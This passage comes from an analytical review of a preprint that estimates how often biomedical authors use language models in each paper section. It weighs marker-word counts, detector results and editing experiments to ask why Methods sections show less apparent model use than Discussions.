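If use is equal in both sections, a model therefore adds about two marker words to every three Methods passages. That is a low rate for a list of up to 379 words that includes "these" and "within", but it is believable if authors mostly ask for grammar corrections. In practice some passages would gain five marker words and others none, so the average could be somewhat higher for the same visibility. Some edited Discussions must also go undetected. If visibility in Discussions is 0.9, true use there is about 76%, and visibility in Methods would have to be 0.42 for use to be equal.

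### Why a model may leave fewer marker words in Methods

Kobak and colleagues found the marker words in abstracts, where methods take up only a sentence or two. Suppose that a model adds a certain word to one in ten of the 255-word Methods passages it edits. In an abstract with 50 words about methods, it would add the word about one time in 50. Authors used a model on an estimated 31% of abstracts in 2024, so the share of abstracts containing the word would be about 0.6 percentage points higher than expected, below the search's threshold of one point. A rare word could still qualify because its frequency would be high relative to the projection, but the search would miss a fairly common one. Holzwarth and colleagues rechecked the list using newer abstracts, which would not recover the missed words.

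Many of the words on the list also suit a Discussion better. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP notes that they include hyperbolic adjectives such as "unparalleled" and "invaluable", which few authors have reason to use when describing laboratory equipment. Common words like "these" and "within" also fit a Methods section, so model editing is unlikely to be nearly invisible there.

Some traces of model editing are words that become less frequent. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares 80 rewritten abstracts, 40 by GPT-5 and 40 by Llama 4 Maverick, with their originals. "We" became less frequent in 28 of the Llama rewrites but in only 7 of the GPT-5 rewrites. Forms of "show" became less frequent in about a third of the rewrites from each model. A Methods section written in the first person has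 many uses of "we" that a model could remove, and searching only for words that have become more common would miss this change.

In the same comparison, visibility depended on the model as well as the section. Em dashes increased in 13 of the GPT-5 rewrites and in none of the Llama rewrites. A word list that detects one model's edits to a Methods section may therefore miss another's. The preprint's simulation could not reveal any of these problems, because it gave every assisted text the same boost in marker words and did not include different kinds of text.

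### Clues in the preprint's own figures

The estimate for Methods could be far too low even if q is close to 1, as Holzwarth and colleagues say it usually is at their chosen cut-off. If 90% of unassisted Methods passages contained a marker word and p_LLM were 0.947, q would be 0.93 and the estimate would be 32% when the true figure was 68%. If 95% of them did, a p_LLM of 0.974 would have the same effect, with q at 0.97. The code and papers are public, so other researchers can calculate q and the expected share for Methods passages, but neither number would give them p_LLM.

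The estimates for full papers show how many assisted papers can be missed when q is high. For 2025, the team's best cut-off gives an estimate of 77%, while the fixed set of 251 words used to compare countries gives 68% for the same papers. If 77% is right, visibility with the smaller set is 0.88. About 84% of unassisted papers would contain at least one of those words, so a visibility of 0.88 means that 98% of assisted papers do. Even so, the estimate would be nine points too low. A full paper is about 20 times as long as one of the passages, which gives a model far more chances to leave a marker word.

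The unexpectedly low 40% for a passage from anywhere in a paper gives a rough idea of how rare marker words are in unassisted Methods prose. If the team had used one word set throughout, that figure would require marker-free passages to be more than four times as common in Methods as in Introductions and Discussions. The factor of four is only a guide, because the team chose a separate cut-off for each part and the estimates have errors of two or three points. It does suggest that unassisted Methods prose contains far fewer of the listed words, which makes it more plausible that a model adds few of them there, but p_LLM could still be high.

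Complete sections partly test the visibility argument, because several edited passages together are more likely to contain a marker word than one passage alone. Suppose authors used models in Methods as often as in Discussions, in 78% of complete sections and 68% of passages, and each edited Methods passage gained an average of 0.64 marker words. A typical assisted Methods section would then gain nearly three marker words, so the estimate for complete Methods sections should be roughly 70%. The actual estimate is 54%, which suggests that authors do use models less in Methods.

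However, the set of marker words probably changes with the length of the text. Most long texts contain at least one common marker word even when people write them unaided, so the team's limit on standard errors tends to rule out sets that include the most common words. If the set used for complete sections detected only half as many added words per passage, the expected estimate would fall to about 58%, close to the actual one.

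The yearly figures are also weak evidence against equal use. If authors used a model equally in both sections and the visibility of editing in each section never changed, the Methods estimate would be a constant fraction of the Discussion estimate, but it rose from 40% in 2024 to 49% in 2025. But random error could explain most of that change, and newer models may leave more marker words in Methods than older ones did.

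### Experiments with edited text

A direct test would count marker words in Discussion and Methods sections after models had edited both. The closest test uses AI detectors. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration*, had models from four families polish, paraphrase or rewrite scientific texts, and built a 100,000-sample collection. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged text that came from a model with the share of model text that the detector flags. A perfect score is 100.

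Yin and Wang's detector for model-edited text scored 83.2 on Introductions, 80.8 on Discussions, 79.2 on Results and 78.8 on Methods. Methods was its lowest score, but only two points below Discussions. An older detector, DetectGPT, scored 68.8 on Methods and 70.1 overall. Yin and Wang trained their detector on edited text from every section and gave it each paragraph's section, so it could learn what edited Methods text looks like. Its score is good evidence that models leave traces in Methods, but we can't tell from it how many of those traces are words on a list drawn from abstracts.

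Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the same instruction to improve the prose of abstracts from four fields. They then ran two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on the results. The table gives the share of edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that each detector flagged.

| Field | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74% | 46% |
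| Computer science | 70% | 36% |
| Political science | 86% | 54% |
| Theology | 92% | 58% |

Edits to chemistry abstracts were about 80% as visible as edits to theology abstracts, whichever detector the researchers used. If Methods and Discussions differed by the same factor, true use in Methods would be about 40% rather than 32%, still well below 68%. The largest difference in the table, between computer science and theology with GPTZero, would raise that estimate to 52%. Abstracts with more numbers and symbols also tended to score lower, though the correlations were weak (about −0.15 to −0.20).

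Pangram flagged 27% of the original theology abstracts, compared with 2% in chemistry, so some of the theology abstracts may have been model-assisted before the experiment began. The true difference between fields may therefore be smaller than in the table. On the other hand, chemistry and theology abstracts both summarise a paper, while a Methods section and a Discussion may have less in common, so the difference between sections could be larger.

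Detection depends more on the amount of editing than on the field. When Gemini refined abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which were written before these tools existed, Pangram missed 36% of them. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram missed fewer than 3%. GPTZero missed 62% of the refined abstracts and 16% of the new ones.

An earlier experiment on Introductions found a wider range of detection rates. In *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)*, Desaire, Isom and Hua (2024) trained a classifier on 23 stylistic features. It detected more than 85% of the Introductions that ChatGPT had written from scratch but only about 30% of those whose grammar ChatGPT had edited.

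These results suggest a version of the visibility argument that doesn't depend on the vocabulary of Methods. If authors had a model write new text for every assisted Discussion but only correct the grammar in every assisted Methods section, the visibility ratio would be about 30/85, or 0.35. That is below the 0.47 needed to explain the whole gap, so the gap could arise even if authors used models equally often in both sections. The word count might respond differently from Desaire and colleagues' classifier, and actual use is surely more mixed, but a modest difference in the kind of help could account for part of the gap.

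王 quotes Andrew Gray of University College London as saying that papers processed with AI show similar features no matter how much of the writing the AI did. The experiments suggest that the features may be similar in kind but become easier to detect as the model writes more of the paper.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, used a mixture model and also obtained lower estimates for Methods and Results, which they call "more procedurally and empirically constrained". But they note that their estimator is relatively insensitive to light proofreading, so it would also give a low figure for Methods if the editing there were light. Their result therefore doesn't settle whether model editing is less common in Methods or just harder to detect there.

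*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* comes close to comparing Discussions with Methods, but its analysis leaves out Methods sections. Models were given ten papers published in 2021 with the abstract, Introduction or Discussion removed, and were asked to write the missing part from the rest of the paper. Pangram classified every text from three of the models as fully AI-generated. For ChatGPT 5.1, which was newly released, it did so for seven of the ten abstracts, eight of the Introductions and nine of the Discussions.

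Any such comparison would also need a control group of texts edited by people. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that professional editing changed the detector scores of papers written before ChatGPT, and that heavier editing changed them more. The scores moved in opposite directions for different types of detector. The changes had more to do with fluency and sentence structure than with meaning, so a detector may partly be responding to polish, whether it comes from a person or a model.

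### Changes in people's own vocabulary

The straight-line baseline could also be wrong by different amounts in different sections. An author who has picked up "crucial" from model-written papers is more likely to use it in a Discussion than in a list of reagents. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* gives some evidence of change outside published papers, comparing talks at a 2024 machine-learning conference with talks from 2021 and 2022. In the talks, the change in a group of words that models favour was 5.8 standard deviations from the average for comparison groups, against 3.4 in the abstracts. Some speakers may have prepared their talks with a model, so these figures don't isolate words that people picked up and used without one.

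Borrowed words would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. An estimate of 68% means that marker-free Discussion passages are now only 32% as common as the line predicts. If authors had used a model on just 32% of Discussion passages, and it had always added a marker word, marker-free passages would still be 68% as common as predicted. To bring that down to 32%, people writing unaided would have had to start adding marker words to more than half of the remaining marker-free passages within about three years. Assuming, as before, that words occur independently, they would have had to add about three marker words for every four passages.

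A smaller change is more plausible and would still matter. If borrowing had reduced marker-free passages by a fifth in Discussions and not at all in Methods, the Discussion estimate would fall from 68% to 60%. If it had reduced them by a fifth in both sections, the estimates would fall to 60% for Discussions and 15% for Methods, and the gap would be wider than reported. Borrowing therefore explains part of the gap only if it is concentrated in Discussions.

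Authors removing suspicious words would have the opposite effect, since most of the words they remove will be in the Introduction and Discussion. Model use in Discussions would then be higher than the estimate, and the gap between the sections could be larger than 36 points.

### An experiment to separate use from visibility

Researchers could measure directly how visible model editing is in each section by using papers published before ChatGPT. They would take one 255-word passage from the Methods and one from the Discussion of each paper, and have several models edit both. Both sections would need the same instructions, ranging from correcting the grammar to rewriting the whole passage. The researchers would then count how many passages contain at least one of the marker words that the preprint's procedure selected for that section, before and after editing.

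With 1,000 papers and a p_human of 0.60, about 400 Methods passages would have no marker word before editing. The share of these that gained one would give visibility to within about 2.5 percentage points (one standard error), as long as few other passages lost theirs. Discussions would need a larger sample because fewer of their passages lack a marker word before editing. Dividing the preprint's estimates by the measured visibility would give corrected figures for each kind of editing.

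The word list needs a separate test, which requires no new model output. The team could repeat its search for excess words in Methods sections instead of abstracts, then recalculate the 32% with the new list. A much higher result would mean the old list had missed edits, as long as neutral words put through the same procedure still gave an estimate near zero.

Neither test would show which kinds of help authors ask for in each section, and the average visibility of model editing depends on that. Researchers could recruit authors who are about to write a paper and ask them to use an editor that records every request to a model and every change they accept. They could then calculate the true rate of use in Methods and in the Discussion from these records, and check how much of it the preprint's method detects from marker words in the finished papers.

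## Do other studies find the same pattern?

The study closest to the preprint is *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025; since revised under a shorter title). It covers the same archive but uses a different method, a mixture model that estimates the share of machine-written sentences, on about 2.06 million PMC papers accepted from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the estimated share rose much more in Introductions and Discussions than in Methods and Results.

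The section trends appear only in a chart without printed values, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The printed figures combine the Introduction and Discussion. The machine-written share of those two sections rose from about 4% to nearly 20% in papers from non-English-speaking countries, and from about 6% to 17% in papers from English-speaking countries. The starting values date from before ChatGPT, so they must be almost entirely error. The later values are lower than the preprint's partly because they count sentences rather than passages.

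The method uses two reference lists, one giving the share of human-written sentences that contain each word and the other giving the share of machine-written sentences that do. Suppose "underscore" occurs in 1% of human-written sentences and 5% of machine-written ones. If 2% of the sentences in a set of Discussion sections contain it, the best-fitting mixture is 75% human-written and 25% machine-written, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%.

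Liu and colleagues do this for many words at once. For each sentence they multiply together the probabilities of the words it contains and of the listed words it lacks, first with the human list (P) and then with the machine list (Q). They then look for the machine-written share α that makes the observed sentences most likely, by maximising

Σ log[(1 − α) × P(sentence) + α × Q(sentence)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences.

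The weak point of Liu and colleagues' section comparison is its lists, which probably describe how people and models write abstracts. The lists come from *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, in which Liang, Zhang and colleagues analysed abstracts from bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints. They did not analyse Introductions from bioRxiv because the server offered no bulk download of full papers.

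Methods sentences differ from abstract sentences, whether people or models write them. Suppose that in Methods "underscore" occurs in 0.5% of human sentences and 2.5% of machine-written ones, still a fivefold difference. If a model wrote a quarter of the sentences, the word would appear in 1% of them, which is the human rate on the abstract list, so the estimate for Methods would be zero. Real estimates use many words, some of them more common in human text, so the error could be smaller or could make the estimate too high. Liu and colleagues also compared their estimates with the scores of two AI detectors and found that the estimates and scores rose together, but they checked this only for abstracts.

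The lists also describe drafting rather than editing. Liang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reduce a human paragraph to an outline and then write a new paragraph from it. Their tests show how much the result depends on what the model did:

| What the model did | Effect on the estimated machine-written share |
|---|---|
| Proofread the text | Rises by about 1 percentage point |
| Restructured the text | About 50% |
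| Generated the text | Up to 97% |

At these rates, restructuring half of every Discussion would give an estimate of about 25%, while proofreading half of every Methods section would barely change the estimate.

One result suggests that the Methods estimates are more than noise. When Liu and colleagues used only Methods and Results to repeat their comparisons between groups of authors, the increases were smaller, but the differences between groups were broadly the same, including the larger rise in non-English-speaking countries. To reproduce those differences, the estimator must have detected some model use in technical prose, though it might still miss more there than in Discussions.

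### The same ranking in computer science

Liang and colleagues found a similar order outside biomedicine. Their full collection contains 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They compared six parts of computer science papers and found a higher share of machine-modified text in abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions than in method and experiment sections. The results for electrical engineering papers were similar. In both fields, abstracts had the highest share and experiment sections the lowest, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, the dissertation that includes this work.

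These sections don't correspond neatly to the biomedical ones. In computer science, a method section often describes a new algorithm and the reasons for its design, while an experiment section covers both the set-up and the outcome of a test. The comparison in electrical engineering is also weaker because the team had 1,000 abstracts per quarter but an average of only 440 method sections, so the two estimates partly describe different papers. Liang and colleagues describe separate reference lists for abstracts and for introductions. If they used one of those for the method and experiment sections, their study would have the same mismatch as Liu's.

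For most fields, the comparison covers only abstracts and introductions. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that a language model had substantially modified by September 2024.

| Papers | Abstracts | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| 15 *Nature* portfolio journals | 8.9% | 9.4% |

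Model use was clearly higher in abstracts than in Introductions only in computer science and mathematics. In the other two rows, the confidence intervals overlap. Holzwarth and colleagues also found little difference in biomedical papers that year, with model use in 32% of abstract passages and 30% of Introduction passages. By December 2025, the gap they measured had grown to eight percentage points, so the difference may be fairly recent.

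Liang and colleagues caution that their method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones. For November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, it estimated shares of 2.4% to 3.4% in the four groups of papers in the table. These errors bring the estimates for different sections closer together, so the true differences may be larger.

### What AI detectors flag

AI detectors provide a check that doesn't depend on a word list drawn from abstracts. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) ran one on manuscripts submitted to ten of its journals from 2021 to 2024. Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* gives results for 46,500 abstracts and 46,021 Methods sections. The detector was Pangram, according to infoDOCKET's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* (2025).

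| Manuscripts submitted | Abstracts flagged | Methods sections flagged |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to September 2022 | 40 of 18,467 (0.22%) | 13 of 18,303 (0.07%) |
| 2024 | 2,749 of 11,959 (23%) | 1,209 of 11,875 (10%) |

The first row predates ChatGPT, so it shows how often the detector was wrong. At those rates, only about 26 of the abstracts and 8 of the Methods sections flagged in 2024 would be mistakes. Evanko and Di Natale noticed that Methods text can be prone to false positives, but here it produced fewer than abstracts did. Chance can't explain the 13-point gap in 2024 either, because the gap's standard error is only about half a point.

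Pangram flagged 12% to 15% of abstracts at three journals and 28% to 33% at two others. These differences between journals can't explain the gap between abstracts and Methods sections, because nearly all the manuscripts contributed both.

Pangram flagged abstracts 2.3 times as often as Methods sections. Holzwarth and colleagues found the same ratio in 2024 passages, with estimates of 32% for abstracts and 14% for Methods. The close match is partly luck, because the AACR classified each text by its average score. If a model wrote all of a 250-word abstract, the average would be close to 1, but 250 model-written words in a 1,250-word Methods section might raise the average to only about 0.2. Long sections are therefore harder to flag, which is the reverse of the problem with word counts. Some of the AACR's 13-point gap between abstracts and Methods probably comes from this averaging.

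Weaker traces in Methods could explain more of the difference. But if authors used a model equally often in Methods and abstracts, Pangram's detection rate in Methods would have to be only 44% of its rate in abstracts to explain all of it. In the editing experiment by Karr and colleagues, which used abstracts, the lowest ratio between Pangram's detection rates for any two fields was 76%. Methods and abstracts may differ more than abstracts from two fields do, but weaker traces could explain the whole difference only if their effect were much larger than the one in that experiment.

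Evanko and Di Natale chose to test abstracts and Methods partly because the submission system already held both as plain text. Their result supports the preprint's low figure for Methods, but they didn't test Discussions, so they can't confirm or refute its high figure for that section. Their sample also includes manuscripts that were never published. Before peer review, the journals rejected manuscripts with flagged text substantially more often than others, so the rates in abstracts and Methods would probably be lower among published papers.

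In 13 biomedical journals, She found flagged passages in 12.4% of 2025 papers. False positives are unlikely to explain that figure, because Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. The analysis didn't include Methods sections, so it can't test the main contrast. But She observed that in highly selective journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, flagged passages were very rare and almost always came near the end, in a section on limitations or in the closing remarks of the Discussion.

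This fits the high estimate for Discussions, but the analysis doesn't give the number of cases, so it's hard to judge how easily chance could explain the result. Without Methods, the Discussion makes up about a third of the median paper in the preprint. If flagged passages fell at random, three out of three would land in the Discussion about one time in 27, and ten out of ten almost never would.

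Human editing could also produce the pattern. One explanation She offers for the rarity of flagged text in these journals is that authors revise more thoroughly when they submit to them. If they revised the closing paragraphs less than the rest, Pangram would flag those paragraphs more often, even if authors used a model no more there than elsewhere.

### A contrary result from neurosurgery

Schneider, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Text in Neurosurgical Publications*, found slightly more flagged text in Methods than in Discussions. They randomly chose 100 of 774 papers from five neurosurgery and spine journals, published in 2023 and 2024, and divided them into 2,452 segments of about 200 words. They flagged a segment only if a trained classifier judged it machine-written and its perplexity was below 100. Perplexity measures how hard it is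 for a language model to predict each next word, and machine-written text tends to score low.

| Part | Segments | Flagged | Rate | False positives expected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 171 | 14 | 8.2% | 1.7 |
| Methods | 429 | 9 | 2.1% | 4.3 |
| Discussion | 553 | 9 | 1.6% | 5.5 |
| Conclusion | 218 | 2 | 0.9% | 2.2 |
| Results | 860 | 6 | 0.7% | 8.6 |
| Introduction | 221 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.2 |
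| Total | 2,452 | 41 | 1.7% | 24.5 |

The last column applies Schneider and colleagues' own estimate of the error rate. Earlier research suggests that each test wrongly flags about 10% of human text. If the two tests err independently, both will wrongly flag about 1% of human segments. More than half of the 41 flags would then be false. Outside the abstracts there were 27 flags, and error alone would produce about 23, so there may be almost no detected model use left to compare between sections.

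The errors are unlikely to be independent or equally common in every section. Both tests tend to flag predictable wording, and Methods sections contain a lot of it. Schneider and colleagues searched only for reviews, meta-analyses and case reports, and 19 of the 20 papers with flagged segments were reviews or meta-analyses. The Methods section of such a paper typically describes a literature search in phrases that many other reviews share. A false-positive rate of 2.1% in Methods sections, instead of 1%, would account for all nine flags there. Schneider and colleagues raise a similar concern about abstracts, whose structured format may lead detectors to flag them wrongly.

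Even if every flag were correct, the difference between Methods and Discussions would mean little. With two fewer flags in Methods, the rates would be equal. The Methods rate is 1.3 times the Discussion rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.2. The true uncertainty is greater, because all 41 flags came from 20 papers and segments of the same paper are not independent. So the Discussion rate could still be twice the Methods rate. Schneider and colleagues themselves found no significant difference between sections once they excluded abstracts.

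They also used these tests knowing that other researchers had validated them on text from older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The tests may have missed most of the text that authors produced with ChatGPT. The preprint also excludes most reviews, so the two studies cover largely different kinds of paper.

### Equal growth across astronomy papers

A more serious challenge comes from astronomy, where Saad and Ting found a similar increase in marker words in every section. They counted their 38 marker words separately in introductions, methods and data sections, results, discussions and conclusions. Across the full text, these words were 2.6 times as frequent in 2025 as in 2015 to 2019. Saad and Ting used the section counts only as a check and didn't estimate model use for each section.

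To see what equal growth implies, suppose that a model multiplies the frequency of marker words by k in the text it works on, and that authors use it on a share β of the text. The overall frequency is then multiplied by

1 + β × (k − 1)

Saad and Ting's simplest calculation for full papers gives a β of 61%, which implies a k of about 3.6. If k were the same in every section, the preprint's figures of 68% for Discussions and 32% for Methods would mean that marker words became 2.8 times as frequent in Discussions but only 1.8 times as frequent in Methods. Saad and Ting describe no such difference between sections.

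But k may be higher in Methods. Suppose authors writing unaided use one marker word per 1,000 words in Methods and two in Discussions, and a model adds five per 1,000 to either. Then k is 6 in Methods and 3.5 in Discussions. With the preprint's shares of model use, marker words would become 2.6 times as frequent in Methods and 2.7 times in Discussions. The growth would look almost equal even though authors used a model twice as often in Discussions.

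The preprint's formula could also produce a large gap if authors used a model equally in both sections and k were the same. Suppose that an unassisted 255-word passage contains an average of 0.25 marker words in Methods and 0.7 in Discussions, and that model use multiplies both averages by 2.6. If the words occur independently, the change in marker-free passages is as follows.

| Section | Marker-free passages before | Marker-free passages after | Estimate from the preprint's formula |
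|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 78% | 52% | 33% |
| Discussion | 50% | 16% | 67% |

The averages are invented to bring the result close to the preprint's. Holzwarth and colleagues chose a separate word set for each section, usually one that nearly every 2025 text matched, so the effect on their estimates could be much smaller. The example still shows that the same papers can produce equal growth in marker words and a wide gap in the estimates.

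Another observation by Saad and Ting makes equal use somewhat more plausible. They could not assign some text, mostly captions, tables, appendices and acknowledgements, to a section. Marker words were rarer in this text but showed the same rise after 2022. If authors used models much less on some kinds of text than on others, k would have to be higher by just the right amount in each to keep the growth the same. That would be quite a coincidence, although a model that adds a fixed number of marker words would at least move k in the right direction.

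However, they estimate model use in 2025 at 75% for abstracts and 54% for the full text of the same papers. The margins of error are wide, at 16 and 8 percentage points, but the preprint's results for abstracts are also high.

### Which studies support the gap

Apart from the preprint, only Liu and colleagues compare Discussions with Methods in a large set of biomedical papers and find more model use in Discussions. The two collections must share many PMC papers, so the agreement is stronger evidence that the methods give consistent results than that the pattern holds in the wider literature. Both methods also rely on word frequencies learned mainly from abstracts, so both could underestimate model use in Methods. The AACR result doesn't have that weakness, so it is the best independent evidence that traces are rarer in Methods, although it has no figures for Discussions.

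| Study | Texts and measure | Result by section | Bearing on the gap between Discussion and Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Machine-written sentences in PMC papers, 2021–2024 | Much larger rise in Introduction and Discussion than in Methods and Results | Supports it |
| Liang and colleagues | Machine-modified sentences in computer science and electrical engineering, to September 2024 | Abstracts, introductions and conclusions above method and experiment sections | Supports a similar gap in other fields |
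| Evanko and Di Natale | Flagged texts in cancer manuscripts, 2024 | Abstracts 23%, Methods 10% | Supports the low figure for Methods only |
| Schneider and colleagues | Flagged segments in 100 neurosurgery papers, 2023–2024 | Methods 2.1%, Discussion 1.6% | Contradicts it, but the difference could easily be chance |
| Saad and Ting | Marker-word frequency in astronomy papers, to 2026 | Similar growth in every section | Contradicts it if models multiply marker words equally in every section |
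| She | Papers with flagged passages in 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Flags in highly selective journals mostly near the end of the Discussion | Cannot test it, because Methods are excluded |

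## Do authors use a model on the whole paper or on chosen passages?

A paper counts equally towards the preprint's 89% whether its author asked a chatbot to correct the English throughout a finished manuscript or only to help with an awkward paragraph in the Discussion.

If everyone who used a model ran it over the whole manuscript, the same papers would show traces in every section. The estimates for the Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion, and for a 255-word passage from any of them, would then all equal the estimate for full papers. If authors chose passages one at a time, the estimates would be higher for longer texts, and they could differ between sections as much as authors' need for help does.

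### What the section estimates imply

Holzwarth and colleagues don't calculate how far model use in different sections overlaps, but their figures for December 2025 set some limits. They estimate model use in 63% of complete Introductions, 54% of Methods sections, 58% of Results and 78% of Discussions. If authors decided separately for each section, the share of papers without any model use would be

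0.37 × 0.46 × 0.42 × 0.22 = 0.016

and 98% of papers would show traces somewhere. If everyone who used a model also used it in the Discussion, the figure for full papers would be 78%, the same as for Discussions. The actual estimate of 89% is about halfway between the two.

At face value, 11% of papers have model use somewhere but not in the Discussion, and 35% have it somewhere but not in Methods. The four section estimates add up to 2.53, so papers with any model use have it in 2.8 of the four sections on average (2.53/0.89).

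A small group of authors who never use a model could produce this much clustering. If 10% of authors never used one, and the other 90% decided separately for each section whether to use one, 89% of papers would show traces. We therefore can't tell from the figure for full papers whether a typical user applies a model to the whole manuscript. That figure also has a standard error of three points, and growing paper length may have inflated it.

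The same reasoning applies within a section. The median Methods section is about five passages long, and 32% of Methods passages show model use. If authors chose those passages independently, about 85% of Methods sections (1 − 0.68⁵) would contain some model use. If authors always used the model on all of a section or none of it, the figure would be 32%. The estimated figure is 54%. Methods sections with any model use therefore have it in an average of 59% of their passages (32% ÷ 54%), or about three in five.

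| Section | Median length in passages | Estimate for passages | Complete sections, if passages were independent | Estimate for complete sections | Share of passages with model use in a section that has any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2.3 | 59% | 87% | 63% | 94% |
| Methods | 5.0 | 32% | 85% | 54% | 59% |
| Results | 7.3 | 46% | 99% | 58% | 79% |
| Discussion | 4.6 | 68% | 99% | 78% | 87% |

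Going by these figures, authors who use a model in the Introduction or Discussion use it on nearly all of that section, while use in Methods is less even. Holzwarth and colleagues also conclude that model use varied within Methods sections, based on the difference between complete and cropped versions.

The weakness of this argument is that the preprint's bound is probably tighter for longer texts, which give a model more chances to leave a marker word. Suppose 54% of authors had a model edit every passage of their Methods section, and each passage gained an average of 0.9 marker words. About 59% of the edited passages would gain at least one, as would nearly 99% of the edited sections. The estimates would then be 32% for passages and 53% for complete sections, almost exactly as reported, even though every author who used a model had used it on the whole section.

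The figures are harder to reconcile with authors running a model over the whole manuscript. If 89% of authors did that, and the model left so few marker words that the estimate for Methods passages was only 32%, the estimate for complete Methods sections should still be about 79%. The actual estimate was 54%, which, as in the earlier test of equal use, would fit only if the word set caught far fewer of the added words in complete sections. The most likely explanation is still that model use is clustered by paper but uneven within each paper, and the evidence for clustering is stronger than the evidence for unevenness.

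### Looking for changes of style within a paper

If a model wrote only some passages of a paper, their style should differ from the rest, whereas if it edited or translated the whole paper, the style should be uniform. DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *GPT Editors, Not Authors* to study preprints on arXiv, a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists.

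They first built a word-based classifier. They took 205 preprints from 2021 and had GPT-3.5 Turbo regenerate the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each. Using two-thirds of the resulting pairs, they gave every word a score,

score = log[(frequency in model text + 0.0001) / (frequency in human text + 0.0001)]

where the small constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero. "Utilization", "realm" and "innovative" have high scores, while "because" and "thank" have low ones. The sum of the scores over a whole text shows how model-like its wording is.

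DeHaan and colleagues then looked for shifts in style with a change-point algorithm, which finds places where the running total of the word scores changes course. The algorithm penalizes each change point it adds. They raised the penalty until no change points were left, then used that penalty, adjusted for how much the word scores varied, to measure how tightly model-like words clump together.

To check the measure, they had a model add one paragraph to human-written texts from 2021, making them about 19% longer on average. These mixed texts scored 0.447, compared with 0.392 for the originals and 0.336 for texts the model regenerated completely.

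DeHaan and colleagues' main analysis covers 2,408 preprints from January 2023 to May 2025. Among papers of similar length, the correlation between model-like wording and abrupt changes of style was only 0.02 and not significant. The two had initially been correlated because both depended on the length of the text. Scores for model-like wording were also correlated between sections, at 0.56 for abstract and conclusion, 0.60 for abstract and introduction, and 0.62 for introduction and conclusion.

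DeHaan and colleagues conclude that authors who use a model usually use it on the whole paper, mostly for editing or translation, and that having it generate only part of a paper is "highly uncommon". They acknowledge that their method can't tell a paper that a model edited throughout from one that it wrote entirely.

The test may have been too weak to detect partial generation. Even in the check, the mixed texts differed from the originals by only about 0.4 standard deviations. Complete regeneration lowered the score by as much as an added paragraph raised it, so the two effects would partly cancel in a collection with both kinds of paper. The correlation could then be close to zero even if many authors had used a model for a single paragraph.

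The correlations between sections are also hard to interpret. "Classification", "synchronization" and "overflow" are among the high-scoring words, so a computer science paper on one of those subjects would score high in every section even if no model was used. Correlations for the 2021 preprints would show how much of the agreement comes from subject matter and personal style, but DeHaan and colleagues don't report them. In addition, the classifier was trained on GPT-3.5 text, while many authors in 2024 and 2025 were using newer models that write differently.

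The study's biggest limitation for this question is that it left out Methods and Results. It covers only the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion or discussion, where model use was highest in the biomedical preprint, at 59% to 68% of passages. The two studies' findings would both hold if authors used a model evenly across those three parts but sparingly in Methods.

### Whole manuscripts, section by section

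Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared all the main sections of each manuscript in *More Versus Better*, a study by the management journal *Organization Science*. They ran the AI detector Pangram on about 230 manuscripts as first submitted, before reviewers or editors could change the text. They chose the manuscripts by the abstract's score: 77 scored above 70%, 49 between 30% and 70%, and 104 below 30%.

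When the abstract scored high, so did every other section on average. Scores were highest in the introduction, theory, discussion and conclusion, but the methods and results also showed meaningful model use. Manuscripts with low-scoring abstracts still showed model use in the body, again more in the sections that are mostly argument. Individual papers varied a lot, and some scored high in the abstract and much lower in the body, or the reverse.

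The biomedical figures suggest this combination, because some papers appear far more model-assisted than others, and within papers the Methods score lower than the Discussion. The scores for longer sections are averages over windows of about 400 words, so length alone doesn't raise them. But Pangram may detect less model use in technical prose. Gartenberg and colleagues also deliberately included many manuscripts with high-scoring abstracts, so their sample can't show how common whole-manuscript use is.

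Authors may more often use a language model throughout a paper when the whole paper is an argument. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) ran the detector Pangram on submissions to two tracks, one for position papers, which argue for a point of view, and one for papers that present evaluations and datasets. Pangram divided each paper into windows of 250 to 350 words.

| 2026 submissions | At least half of windows flagged | At least 90% flagged | All flagged |
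|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| Evaluations and datasets | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |

Among papers with at least half of their windows flagged, Pangram flagged every window in 40% of the position papers but in only 5% of the evaluation and dataset papers. Here too, weaker detection in technical text could explain some of the difference.

Switching to windows of about 100 words cut the share of position papers flagged in every window from 28.2% to 2.16%. That drop is poor evidence that authors used a model on only some passages, because at this setting Pangram missed at least one window in each of ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT.

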